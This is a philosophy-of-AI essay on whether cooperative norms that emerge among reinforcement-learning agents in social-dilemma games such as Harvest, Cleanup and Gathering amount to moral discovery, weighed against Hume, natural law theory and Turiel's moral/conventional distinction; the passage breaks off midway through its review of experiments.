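# Emergent social norms in multi-agent reinforcement learning as evidence for bottom-up moral learning

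## The agents, the games and the question

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents share a simulated world and each learns by trial and error how to act in it. In some of these worlds, the agents learn to share a resource, punish one another, divide goods evenly or follow an arbitrary custom, although no programmer wrote those behaviours into them. These findings are relevant to bottom-up moral learning, which means acquiring moral behaviour or knowledge from experience and interaction instead of from stated principles. The strength of each finding as evidence depends on what the designers put into the rewards, the rules and the agents.

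### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The observation is often a small window of coloured pixels around the agent, and the actions are stepping, turning and firing a beam. A policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In most of this work, the policy uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and learning changes those numbers to increase the total reward.

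Later rewards count for less than early ones. The quantity that agent $i$ learns to raise is the discounted return,

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_{i,t}\right]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average over chance events in the world and in the agents' choices. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set $\gamma$ to 0.99 by default. At that setting an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01.

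Their agents used a method called Q-learning. For each situation $s$ and action $a$ the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that will follow, and it corrects the estimate from experience:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the agent's prediction error, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation $s'$, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one error moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes acts at random because it cannot learn the value of actions it never tries. In this study, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% during training. Other algorithms also aim to raise the return but adjust the policy more directly.

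Neither formula contains another agent's reward. A self-interested learner is an agent that learns only from its own environmental reward, with no term for others' rewards or for any rule.

A Markov game extends the scheme to several agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and an observation function that determines how much of the state each agent can see. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the actions of all the agents, and each agent has its own reward function. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained were independent learners, meaning that each treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about how the other was learning. Each agent's environment therefore keeps changing as the other learns. An action that earns a high reward early in training may earn a low one later, once the other agent has learned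 a response to it.

Delay is a further difficulty. Suppose an agent eats the last apple in a patch, and nothing ever grows there again. The agent is rewarded at once, but the shortage of apples comes hundreds of steps later, after it and its neighbours have each taken hundreds of other actions, and no signal marks which one caused it. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) write that both animals and algorithms are prone to error when learning to link actions to delayed consequences. They count this, along with the need to coordinate as a group, among the reasons why cooperation over time is hard to find.

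### The two-player dilemma

Game theorists study the conflict between individual and common interest in a very small model. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each receives $R$, the reward. If both defect, each receives $P$, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives $T$, the temptation, and the cooperator receives $S$, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

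1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation is better than being the one exploited.
3. $2R > T + S$: steady cooperation is better than an even mix of exploiting and being exploited.
4. $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The fourth condition yields three classic games. Leibo and colleagues illustrate them with these payoffs:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Motive to defect |
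|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) presents chicken as two cars approaching an intersection. Each driver does best by going while the other stops, but both do badly if both go. In the stag hunt, a stag is worth more than a hare but takes two hunters to catch, so a hunter who doubts the other will join settles for a hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each can stay silent, which helps the other, or confess.

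The last game is the hardest for a self-interested learner, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating then earns on average

$$3q + 0(1-q) = 3q,$$

while defecting earns

$$4q + 1(1-q) = 3q + 1.$$

Defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If two learners start by choosing at random, each cooperates with probability $q = 1/2$. Their estimates move towards 1.5 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting, so both start to defect more often. That lowers $q$ and both averages, but defecting still earns 1 more, so both continue to shift towards it. Eventually both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

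Cooperation need not decline smoothly. An agent that has not cooperated for some time may still hold a high estimate of cooperation from earlier rounds, return to it, and give it up again after a few sucker's payoffs. The argument also assumes that every round is a fresh start. If the agents can remember earlier rounds, a policy such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates for as long as the partner does, can reduce a defector's later payoffs. Still, the arithmetic fits a wider pattern. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) write that agents learning with no information about one another usually fail to resolve social dilemmas unless the environment happens to favour them.

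### When cooperation takes many steps

Real-world cooperation, such as sharing a fishery or keeping a canal clear, takes a long series of acts, and people can do it well, badly or only partly. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies rather than single actions, and their definition of a sequential social dilemma has become the standard starting point.

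The definition uses two disjoint sets of policies for a Markov game, $\Pi^C$ for cooperation and $\Pi^D$ for defection. The average long-run return is $R$ when cooperators play each other and $P$ when defectors play each other. When a cooperator plays a defector, the cooperator's average is $S$ and the defector's is $T$. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if there are starting states from which these averages satisfy the four conditions. In such a game, all agents do better if all cooperate than if all defect, yet greed, fear or both give each agent a motive to defect.

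Leibo and colleagues classify policies as cooperative or defecting using a measure of behaviour and two cut-off points. In their apple-collecting game Gathering, the measure is how often an agent fires a beam that can temporarily remove its rival. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. "Cooperation" in this literature is thus a label that researchers apply to a pattern of behaviour, and the agent need not have a corresponding concept.

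When agents learn policies rather than choose single actions, the same outcome can also have different causes. An agent must learn whether to cooperate while it is still learning how, and cooperating and defecting can differ in difficulty. Both letting a partner through a narrow corridor and blocking a rival's way take coordination. If agents don't attack each other, they may have incentives to stay peaceful, or they may never have learned to aim. The payoff matrix alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

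A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so Hughes and colleagues replace it with two curves. One shows what a cooperator earns for each number of other cooperators, and the other shows what a defector earns. Their version of a social dilemma requires that an agent earn more when everyone cooperates than when nobody does, and more than it would as the only cooperator. It also requires fear, greed or both. Fear now means that defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it pays more when many do. Their version has no counterpart to the condition $2R > T + S$. Hughes and colleagues call such a game intertemporal when defection is always the best choice over a short enough horizon, so that the gain from defecting is immediate and the harm comes later.

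### Harvest and Cleanup

Much of the research uses two grid worlds of this kind. In Hughes and colleagues' versions, five agents move about a map, and each sees a square of 15 by 15 cells. An agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which each agent gains by using up a resource they all share. Apples grow back only within two grid steps of other apples. An empty spot's chance of growing an apple at each time step is 0.005 with one neighbouring apple, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. If the neighbours stay uneaten, a spot with three or more refills after 20 time steps on average, and a spot with one refills after 200. If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 time steps. Agents cooperate through restraint, leaving sparse patches alone and picking where apples are plentiful.

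Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which someone must give up reward to supply something everyone shares. Apples grow in a field and depend on a river some distance away. On each step, waste enters the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just above that level, so there are no apples to eat until an agent clears some of the waste. Agents can do this with a cleaning beam, but cleaning earns no reward and takes them away from the field.

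A group in Cleanup can fail in two ways. One is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without doing any of the work that produces it. The other is the start-up problem, which means that joint work is hard to begin when too few others have joined or their efforts conflict. An agent that happens to clean while nobody else does may clear too little to bring any apples, and so get no sign that cleaning is useful.

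In both worlds agents can also fine one another with a beam. When the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 unit of reward and the target loses 50, the reward for fifty apples. Some other versions use a time-out instead of a fine.

To check that these worlds are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced roles on the agents. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents unable to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success so that they would clean. The earnings of the two kinds of agent then fit the pattern the definition requires.

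### Equilibrium, convention and norm

When training settles down, a population is often near an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. If players do not randomise, the stag hunt has two equilibria, both players hunting stag and both hunting hare. Chicken also has two, and in each of them only one player yields. Players who can watch a common signal, such as a traffic light, can also reach what game theorists call correlated equilibria.

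A convention is a special sort of equilibrium. Drivers in the United States keep to the right because other drivers there do, and keeping to the left would serve as well if everyone did it. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 analysis on cases like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out its clauses. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if:

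1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that all conform to some alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, if at least all but one conformed to that.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The fourth clause distinguishes conventions from other equilibria, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would prefer that the other stop defecting. The fifth captures the arbitrariness of conventions.

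Lewis's definition, taken literally, excludes most reinforcement-learning agents. A network that maps pixels to movements may have no expectations about others, and it is not capable of common knowledge. Some philosophers think the definition is too strict even for people. Tyler Burge describes an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that they follow a convention even though they don't know an alternative exists. The experiments need only a looser definition, in which a convention is one of several workable shared patterns and each agent follows it because the others do.

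Vinitsky and colleagues define a social norm as a shared pattern of behaviour upheld by sanctions, which are acts that reward or punish another agent for what it did. Their everyday example is the car horn. A driver has an opportunity to sanction whenever another driver is within earshot, and honking counts as disapproval while silence counts as approval. In their simulated worlds, the equivalent of the horn is a beam that punishes whomever it hits. This scheme is convenient to compute, but it counts an agent as approving even when it is just too busy eating to fire. The designers also stipulate which events are sanctions. This matters because an agent can harm another without sanctioning it, for example by shooting a rival to clear it away from an apple rather than in response to something the rival did.

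Sanctions can change which outcomes are stable. Suppose every defection in the prisoner's dilemma above brings a fine of 2. Defecting then earns $3q - 1$ on average and cooperating earns $3q$, so the learner that drifted towards defection now drifts towards cooperation. But where fining reduces the punisher's own reward, as in Harvest, each agent does better if another agent does it. Norms can also help a group settle on one of several equilibria. Neither function guarantees a good result. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that real norms may discriminate unfairly or preserve an inefficient economy, and that some are "silly rules" that neither help nor harm.

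Philosophers disagree about how close conventions and norms are. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because people who break them frustrate others' preferences and invite reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, since rational agents could keep up a convention without enforcing it or regarding it as binding. Others define norms by expectations rather than sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* traces to Thomas Schelling and Cristina Bicchieri the view that a norm lasts because people prefer to conform if others do, and believe that others will. A norm of either sort may have little to do with morality, since someone can break a convention of etiquette or fashion without doing anything immoral.

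### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

Engineers who want machines to behave morally must choose where the morality comes from. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sorted the options into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, terms still in use. A top-down designer encodes an ethical theory or a list of rules, which the machine uses to rank its options. A bottom-up designer relies on learning, or on genetic algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) states a modest engineering goal, to build agents that act "as if" they were moral, and sets aside whether a machine could really be a moral agent. An experiment can therefore meet the engineering goal without answering the philosophical question.

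In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place ways of building moral agents on a continuum from rules to learning. Rules can contradict one another or miss unforeseen cases. Learning adapts better but offers no guarantees, and in social dilemmas agents may learn inefficient norms. Tennant and colleagues favour mixtures of the two, such as learning with a reward term that designers add to represent a moral principle or an inner motive. The agents that Hughes and colleagues built, with an added reward term representing a dislike of inequality, are one such mixture.

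Tennant and colleagues place systems that learn from human feedback at the bottom-up end. These systems, which include language models that companies tune on people's ratings of their answers, learn from moral judgments that people have already made. A population of self-interested learners in Harvest has no such judgments to learn from, so it is a purer test of whether interaction alone can produce anything moral. But Harvest's designers still decided in advance that apples would be rewarding, that overpicked patches would die, and that agents could fine one another with a beam.

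The question is whether agents that come to cooperate, share or punish in such worlds have discovered something about how agents ought to treat one another, or have only found a stable way to coordinate under rewards and rules that people chose for them. The first possibility resembles the natural law view that reason or experience can reveal moral requirements.

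## What would count as discovering morality

Suppose the agents in Harvest learn to leave sparse patches alone and to fine any neighbour that strips one. Two observers with different views of what morality is could agree on everything the agents did and still disagree about whether the agents had discovered anything moral. Their views would also lead them to expect different behaviour from many populations trained separately.

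### Natural law

Theories of natural law hold that a single body of moral law, rooted in nature, binds all human societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* takes the theory of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas as its model. Aquinas defined law in general as "an ordinance of reason for the common good" (as translated in *The Natural Law Theory of St. Thomas Aquinas*), made and announced by someone responsible for the community. In his theory, God makes natural law, and people learn what it requires by reasoning about the goods to which their nature inclines them, such as staying alive, bringing up children and living in society.

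According to *Treatise on Law*, a set of notes on Aquinas's text, this reasoning moves from general principles, which are right for everyone and known to everyone, to particular rules, which have exceptions and which some people get wrong. For instance, people should return goods they hold in trust, but not to an owner who means to use them against the country. As an example of a whole people getting a rule wrong, Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that the ancient Germans saw nothing wrong with theft.

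Aquinas's account of natural law suggests that populations of learners would share broad principles and differ in detail. This is hard to test because a population that diverges from the others may simply be mistaken. An experimenter would have to specify before training which features belong to the general principles. Aquinas also would not accept the right behaviour as proof of discovery, because rational creatures grasp natural law, whereas a network can leave the last apple in a patch without grasping any reason to do so.

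The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius made the view less dependent on theology. In 1625 he argued that human beings need a peaceful, ordered life with their own kind, and he derived from this need rules such as keeping promises, leaving others' property alone and making good any damage. He added that the rules would have some force even if there were no God. Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, also dropped the assumption that people are sociable by nature. In his account, people want the same scarce things and fear one another, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. With no power over them all, they live in a state of war. Each can work out that peace would be safer, that each should give up as much liberty as the others will give up in return, and that people should keep the agreements they make. Hobbes called these conclusions laws of nature and described them as "theorems"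 about what preserves people.

Hobbes's people resemble self-interested learners, but his theory gives no reason to expect such learners to behave well. He held that the laws of nature always oblige people to want peace, but oblige them to act peacefully only when they can trust others to do the same, because anyone who obeyed the laws while others did not would become prey. He would therefore expect a population without enforcement to defect. Bad behaviour would not refute other natural law theorists either. *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018), a set of course notes, explains that John Locke thought people have property rights even without a state, while Hobbes thought they have none. Widespread theft would not count against Locke, who could say that the thieves were violating rights. A theory of what agents ought to do predicts their behaviour only if they can find out what they ought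 to do and have a motive to do it.

### Morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation is an evolutionary version of the idea that moral rules serve life in groups. It holds that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation that human groups face repeatedly. Curry distinguishes seven solutions: helping kin, supporting one's group, returning favours, showing bravery, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting prior possession. Curry's team searched ethnographic records from 60 societies and found that people almost always approved of these behaviours.

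The theory also needs behaviour with no bearing on a group's success, such as a taste for chocolate over vanilla, to attract no moral judgment, but anthropologists have described communities that condemn a widow for eating fish. The theory suggests that a population of learners will develop only rules that are useful in its game. Harvest has no families, so it should produce no duties to kin, but it might well produce rules about possession. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser have defended a form of moral realism from similar premises.

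*Morality as Cooperation Part II* (Hutchins, 2024) extends the theory from humans to intelligent agents of any kind. It starts with a group of selfish agents that have different objectives. One may want profit and another biodiversity, but both can use resources and protection from attack, so both can gain by cooperating. The payoffs resemble those of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Hutchins argues that under these conditions the agents "will be forced to derive a protocol for cooperating", and calls this protocol a moral code.

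A moral code limits what agents may do without telling them what to do, so agents with different aims and tactics can obey the same one. Hutchins describes the reasoning that leads to it in three steps:

1. An agent judges particular acts by their effect on itself. The killing of a competitor may seem good, and the killing of a trading partner bad.
2. The agent generalises to kinds of act, and finds that killing usually disrupts cooperation.
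3. It asks what would happen if everyone could act that way in similar circumstances, a test Hutchins takes from Immanuel Kant. If this would generally hinder other agents in pursuing their objectives, the act is wrong.

Hutchins expects the resulting code to protect liberty and property and to forbid harm and deception. It must also require members to punish free riders, because a code without enforcement would not be stable. And it should be short, since every rule takes effort to follow and enforce.

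The argument depends heavily on the word "forced". The two learners in the prisoner's dilemma also stood to gain from cooperation, but they still drifted into defection. A self-interested learner responds to a group benefit only if its own actions bring it a share. The Kantian step also needs a motive. Hutchins offers the practical one that agents will agree more readily to a code that benefits everyone, but this gives an agent no reason to consider those whose agreement it does not need.

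Hutchins's proposed experiment would not test the claim about derivation, because the agents would not work out a code for themselves. Reinforcement learners would pursue their own objectives in a simulated world, and each would be born into a group with a fixed code. Hutchins judged in 2024 that negotiating over codes was probably beyond language models, so designers would assign the codes "by fiat" and let an evolutionary algorithm improve them according to how well each group did. The experiment could show which codes serve groups best and how selfish agents exploit the loopholes. It would also distinguish forbidden actions from merely bad moves. In Harvest, an agent's policy doesn't reveal whether it leaves an apple uneaten because eating it is forbidden or because eating it is a bad move.

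### Hume on justice as a convention

David Hume agreed that rules of justice serve human needs, but he thought people had invented them. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?* (1740), he called the rules artificial, though "not arbitrary". He was willing to call them laws of nature because he thought an obvious invention that every human group needs is natural to the species.

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume traced rules about property to two facts. People care most about themselves and those close to them, and the goods they want are scarce and easy to take. In *Of Justice* (1751), he imagined changing these facts. If nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone cared for strangers as for themselves, nobody would think of dividing property. If a city were starving under siege, its people would seize what food they could, and the rules would lapse.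 Rules about property therefore hold only in conditions between plenty and desperation. An experimenter could test this in Harvest by changing the rate at which apples grow back. If every apple grew back at once, or if waiting brought no new apples, agents would gain nothing from restraint.

Hume's account of how property rules begin closely resembles reinforcement learning. Without making any promises, people each notice that they benefit from leaving others' goods alone if others do the same. The rule gains strength slowly, through "repeated experience of the inconveniences of transgressing it". Hume compares this to two men in a boat who come to row in time without a spoken agreement.

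Hume's comparison of respect for property to two men rowing a boat understates the temptation to cheat, because a thief gets the goods whereas a rower who stops gets nowhere. Rowing is closer to the stag hunt, and respect for property is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Hume partly recognized this problem. He conceded that a single just act may harm the person who does it, but replied that the whole scheme benefits everyone, since society would dissolve without it. He admitted that people in a large society, unlike those in a small one, lose sight of this benefit and follow nearer interests. Self-interested learners with a discount factor of 0.99 are short-sighted in the same way.

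Hume expected the broad rules of justice to recur and the details to vary. He observed that birds of one species build the same nest in every age, which is a mark of instinct. People's houses differ in shape and material, but all have roofs and walls because they serve the same purposes. He also argued that the rules of justice are too numerous to come from instinct, and that where several rules would work equally well, people rely on slight analogies to choose, as when they award a thing to whoever held it first. His view suggests that most populations of learners in a suitably scarce world will have some rule about who gets which apples, but that the rule may differ between populations.

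This explains only why people keep the rules. Hume separately explained why they call it virtuous to do so, by appealing to sympathy. People feel uneasy at an injustice even when it cannot affect them, because they share the feelings of those it hurts. Education and politicians can strengthen this response, but "nature must furnish the materials". Hume also insisted that an outward act has merit only as a sign of the motive behind it. By this standard, a population of self-interested learners could invent justice and still have no moral attitude towards it. Philosophers still dispute how much game theory can explain about morality, and Hume's distinction suggests that one reason is that a model may show why following a rule is advantageous without showing why anyone approves of it.

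### Appropriateness without convergence

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) takes the conventional side of Hume's account further. It defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Unlike Lewis's definition, this one requires no common knowledge, so it can apply to simple networks. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it, and that pattern must hold among strangers across a large group. What people find appropriate depends on context, changes over time and is often arbitrary. It frequently helps people cooperate, but Leibo and colleagues note that it can also stabilise bad behaviour.

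In the same group's next paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against the idea that rational agents would all arrive at one ethics given enough time, information and freedom from bias. They call this idea the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace with another and still have a consistent geometry. They also doubt it on empirical grounds, because many disagreements persist when people have more education, information and time to think. A defender of the axiom could answer that no real conversation has come near the ideal conditions. Leibo and colleagues prefer to treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it.

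Although they reject convergence, they accept that cultures share some "thin" moral principles and that condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes is widespread. But they deny that people inside a culture can tell which of its rules others would also accept. Breaking an important rule may bring the same punishment as breaking a silly one, so people can't work this out from the punishment.

Hume thought people could tell property from a food taboo by its usefulness, because society needs property and can do without the taboo. He admitted that the two look equally strange to anyone who inspects only the objects, since nothing in an apple marks it as mine. A simulation can test whether a particular group needs a rule. The experimenter can delete the rule, run the population again and measure whether it does worse, which no member of a real society can do. Under the appropriateness framework,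 we would expect some rules to be useless, the useless rules to differ between populations, and agents to enforce them as firmly as the useful ones.

### The moral/conventional distinction

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that moral norms and conventions differ in kind, and that young children already know this. Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich review the evidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. In a typical study, a researcher tells a child about one child pushing another off a swing and asks whether this is wrong. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. If the child says yes to each, the researcher classes the judgment as moral. Children usually think that wearing pyjamas to school, by contrast, is wrong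 only where a rule forbids it. Most children distinguish the two kinds of wrong by their fourth birthday. They tend to explain moral wrongs by the harm they do and conventional ones by rules, expectations or punishment.

Turiel thought that children could work out the moral rule against hitting without being told it. A child sees the victim's pain, connects it with their own experience of pain, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and concludes that people ought not to hit each other. Machery and Stich object that the last step does not follow, because the fact that an unhurt victim would be preferable does not logically imply that anyone ought to do anything, and Turiel does not explain how to get from one to the other. A self-interested learner also lacks the response to another's pain that this process depends on. When an agent in Harvest fines its neighbour,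 its own reward does not reflect the neighbour's loss.

Critics have asked whether the distinction holds outside the West. Richard Shweder and colleagues questioned Hindus around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and residents of a middle-class neighbourhood in Chicago. The Indians judged it a serious moral offence for a widow to eat fish, or for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. Turiel's side replied that the two groups disagreed about facts, and that the Hindus were also condemning harm. The Hindus believed that the son's meal would deny his father's soul salvation, and that fish would stir the widow's desires and lead her to offend her husband's spirit.

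Jonathan Haidt and colleagues therefore asked people whether anyone was hurt in stories such as one about a family that eats its dead dog. Participants in Recife, a poor city in Brazil, were more likely than those in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences, although social class made more difference than location. But Haidt's team asked about punishment, which Turiel's school does not accept as a mark of a moral judgment, and did not ask whether an authority could permit the act. In two later studies, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked about both harm and authority. Many participants still gave the moral pattern of answers about acts they called harmless.

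In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stich and colleagues objected that most of the supporting studies used playground offences. They asked instead about whipping, slavery and other serious harms, and the answers departed sharply from Turiel's pattern, which suggests that the features he grouped together do not always occur together. Defenders have challenged the study's methods and analysis, and Victor Kumar adds that a natural category can have exceptions. Edward Royzman and colleagues defend the central role of harm. They repeated an experiment in which Shaun Nichols had found that people treat a disgusting act, a dinner guest spitting in his own water glass, much like a moral offence. In their version, 71% of participants said that the other guests had suffered from the spitting.

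Leibo and colleagues write in a footnote that critics have "effectively rebutted" Turiel, and cite Machery and Stich's review. But Machery and Stich are more cautious, writing that "the jury is still out" on whether Turiel's definition of morality holds across cultures. Some philosophers would drop the distinction between morality and convention altogether. Sackris argues in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that moral judgment may not be a distinctive kind of judgment. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) contrasts Turiel's tradition with a model in which people acquire norms together with motives to comply and to punish violators, much as agents in some simulations do.

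Even if Turiel is right, his test identifies moral judgments but does not show which of them are true. Machery and Stich stress this difference, which they think some of Turiel's followers have blurred. A population's norms could pass every part of the test, and so count as moral norms, but still be mistaken.

### Six questions for an experiment

The views differ on which features of a learned norm matter. For each question, the table gives one view on which the answer is essential and another on which it matters little or not at all.

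| Question | Essential | Matters little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Did the designers supply the norm or the motive? | Turiel and Hutchins: agents can work the rule out for themselves | Leibo and colleagues: norms owe their force to precedent and approval, whatever their source |
| Does its content recur across runs? | Natural law and morality as cooperation: shared needs lead to shared principles | Turiel: the test is how an individual treats a rule, whoever else has it |
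| Does it survive without sanctions? | Turiel: a moral wrong stays wrong when no rule forbids it | Hobbes and Hutchins: sound rules need enforcement |
| Does it protect those who cannot retaliate? | Aquinas and Turiel: what others are owed does not depend on their strength | Hume: justice applies only among rough equals |
| Does it extend to new partners and situations? | Turiel: moral rules hold in other places and times | Leibo and colleagues: appropriate behaviour varies with context |
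| Can agents reject a bad norm? | Natural law: a higher standard overrides custom | Leibo and colleagues: norms change, but no timeless standard ranks them |

Agents have a stronger claim to have discovered a norm if their designers supplied only a motive than if they supplied the norm itself. Aquinas began from natural inclinations and Hume from a natural capacity for sympathy, so an added reward for others' welfare might stand in for either. The strength of the claim then depends on how much the resulting norm differs from the motive. Agents rewarded for equal shares discover very little when they learn to share equally, but agents rewarded merely for one another's welfare would discover more if they arrived at a rule about possession. The environment can also build in a norm. For example, if agents have a beam whose only function is to fine others, punishment is an obvious thing to learn.

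A norm that appears in every run of Harvest may reflect the game's design, since every run has the same map, apples and beam. Mutual defection also recurs in the prisoner's dilemma, so recurrence alone is not enough to count as a moral discovery. Better evidence would be a principle that recurs across many different environments while its details vary, much as Hume observed that all houses have roofs and walls but differ in shape and materials. Equal division, which Brian Skyrms has studied in evolutionary models, is one candidate.

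Hume described a case in which someone borrows money in secret and nobody else will ever know whether the borrower repays it. He supposed that every moralist would say the duty to repay remains. To test whether simulated agents comply without sanctions, an experimenter can put them in the borrower's position by switching off the fines. The experimenter must let learning continue, because a policy that no longer changes will keep complying whatever first produced the compliance. Under the 2024 definition by Leibo and colleagues, the norm would end when the approval and disapproval that upheld it ended, even if the behaviour continued.

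The powerless are the hardest case for any view that builds morality on mutual advantage. Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humanity would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people at all, and the creatures could own nothing. He remarked that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had "tempted" them to imagine that they stood in this relation to them, and to throw off even the restraints of humanity. Hobbes's argument also depends on equality, since people who could never be killed would have little to fear from war. In Harvest, an experimenter could take the beam away from some agents and see whether the others still left them their apples. The unarmed agents would have to look different, because otherwise the armed ones might spare them only because they could not tell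 who was unarmed.

Hume predicted that rules would extend to new partners in stages, beginning within a family, spreading to a society of several families, and reaching other societies once people trade with them. A population that robs strangers at first but respects them after regular dealings would fit his account better than Turiel's, which implies that a moral rule should cover strangers from the start. Experimenters also have to rule out a failure of perception. A network that has only seen blue agents may fail to recognise a red one as an agent and rob it for that reason.

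In Sophocles' play, Antigone defies a royal edict in the name of a higher law, and Libertarianism.org's encyclopedia entry *natural law* uses her to illustrate the view that human rules are invalid when they conflict with such a law. Hume held, without appealing to a higher law, that a civil law loses its authority when it goes against all the interests of society. An experimenter could place trained agents in a group that punishes useful behaviour and see whether they abandon the group's rule. Abandoning it would not be enough to show that they had recognised the rule as unfair, because a self-interested learner will drop any rule that leaves it worse off, fair or unfair. Stronger evidence would come from an agent that gave up a norm it profited from because the norm harmed others.

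## Experiments with agents that seek only their own reward

The experiments with the least built-in morality use self-interested agents, which earn reward only by eating or hunting. If these agents develop a rule about sharing or restraint, no designer gave them a moral motive to follow it, although the payoffs and available actions may have made the rule likely. The main examples are three studies that DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, published between 2017 and 2020. More recent work adds agents that adapt to how their partners learn.

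### Peace and conflict over apples

In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a small map. Each apple brings a reward of 1 and reappears a fixed time after an agent takes it. An agent can "tag" its rival by hitting it twice with a beam, which removes the rival from the game for a set period. Tagging itself brings no reward or penalty, so the only reason to learn it is that the tagger can collect apples without competition while the rival is away.

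In a 2017 study, Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a tagged agent stayed away, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a tag removed the rival for longer. These differences emerged early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

To classify the dilemma, the researchers estimated its payoffs from trained policies. They took cooperative policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and defecting policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They then paired these policies in every combination and averaged the rewards over episodes of the game to obtain $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$. Most of the settings that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a peaceful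 rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because two aggressive agents tended to tag each other in turn, which gave each some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got no such time.

No agent in Gathering chose between a peaceful policy and an aggressive one, because each learned under a single set of conditions. The peaceful agents had little to gain by shooting, so their peacefulness is not evidence of restraint. It fits Hume's claim that people who have everything in abundance have no use for rules about property. Hume also expected people to invent such rules when goods are moderately scarce, but in Gathering scarcity led to shooting. The game is a weak test of his account, however, because apples reappear at the same speed whatever the agents do, and the pair lose only time by fighting.

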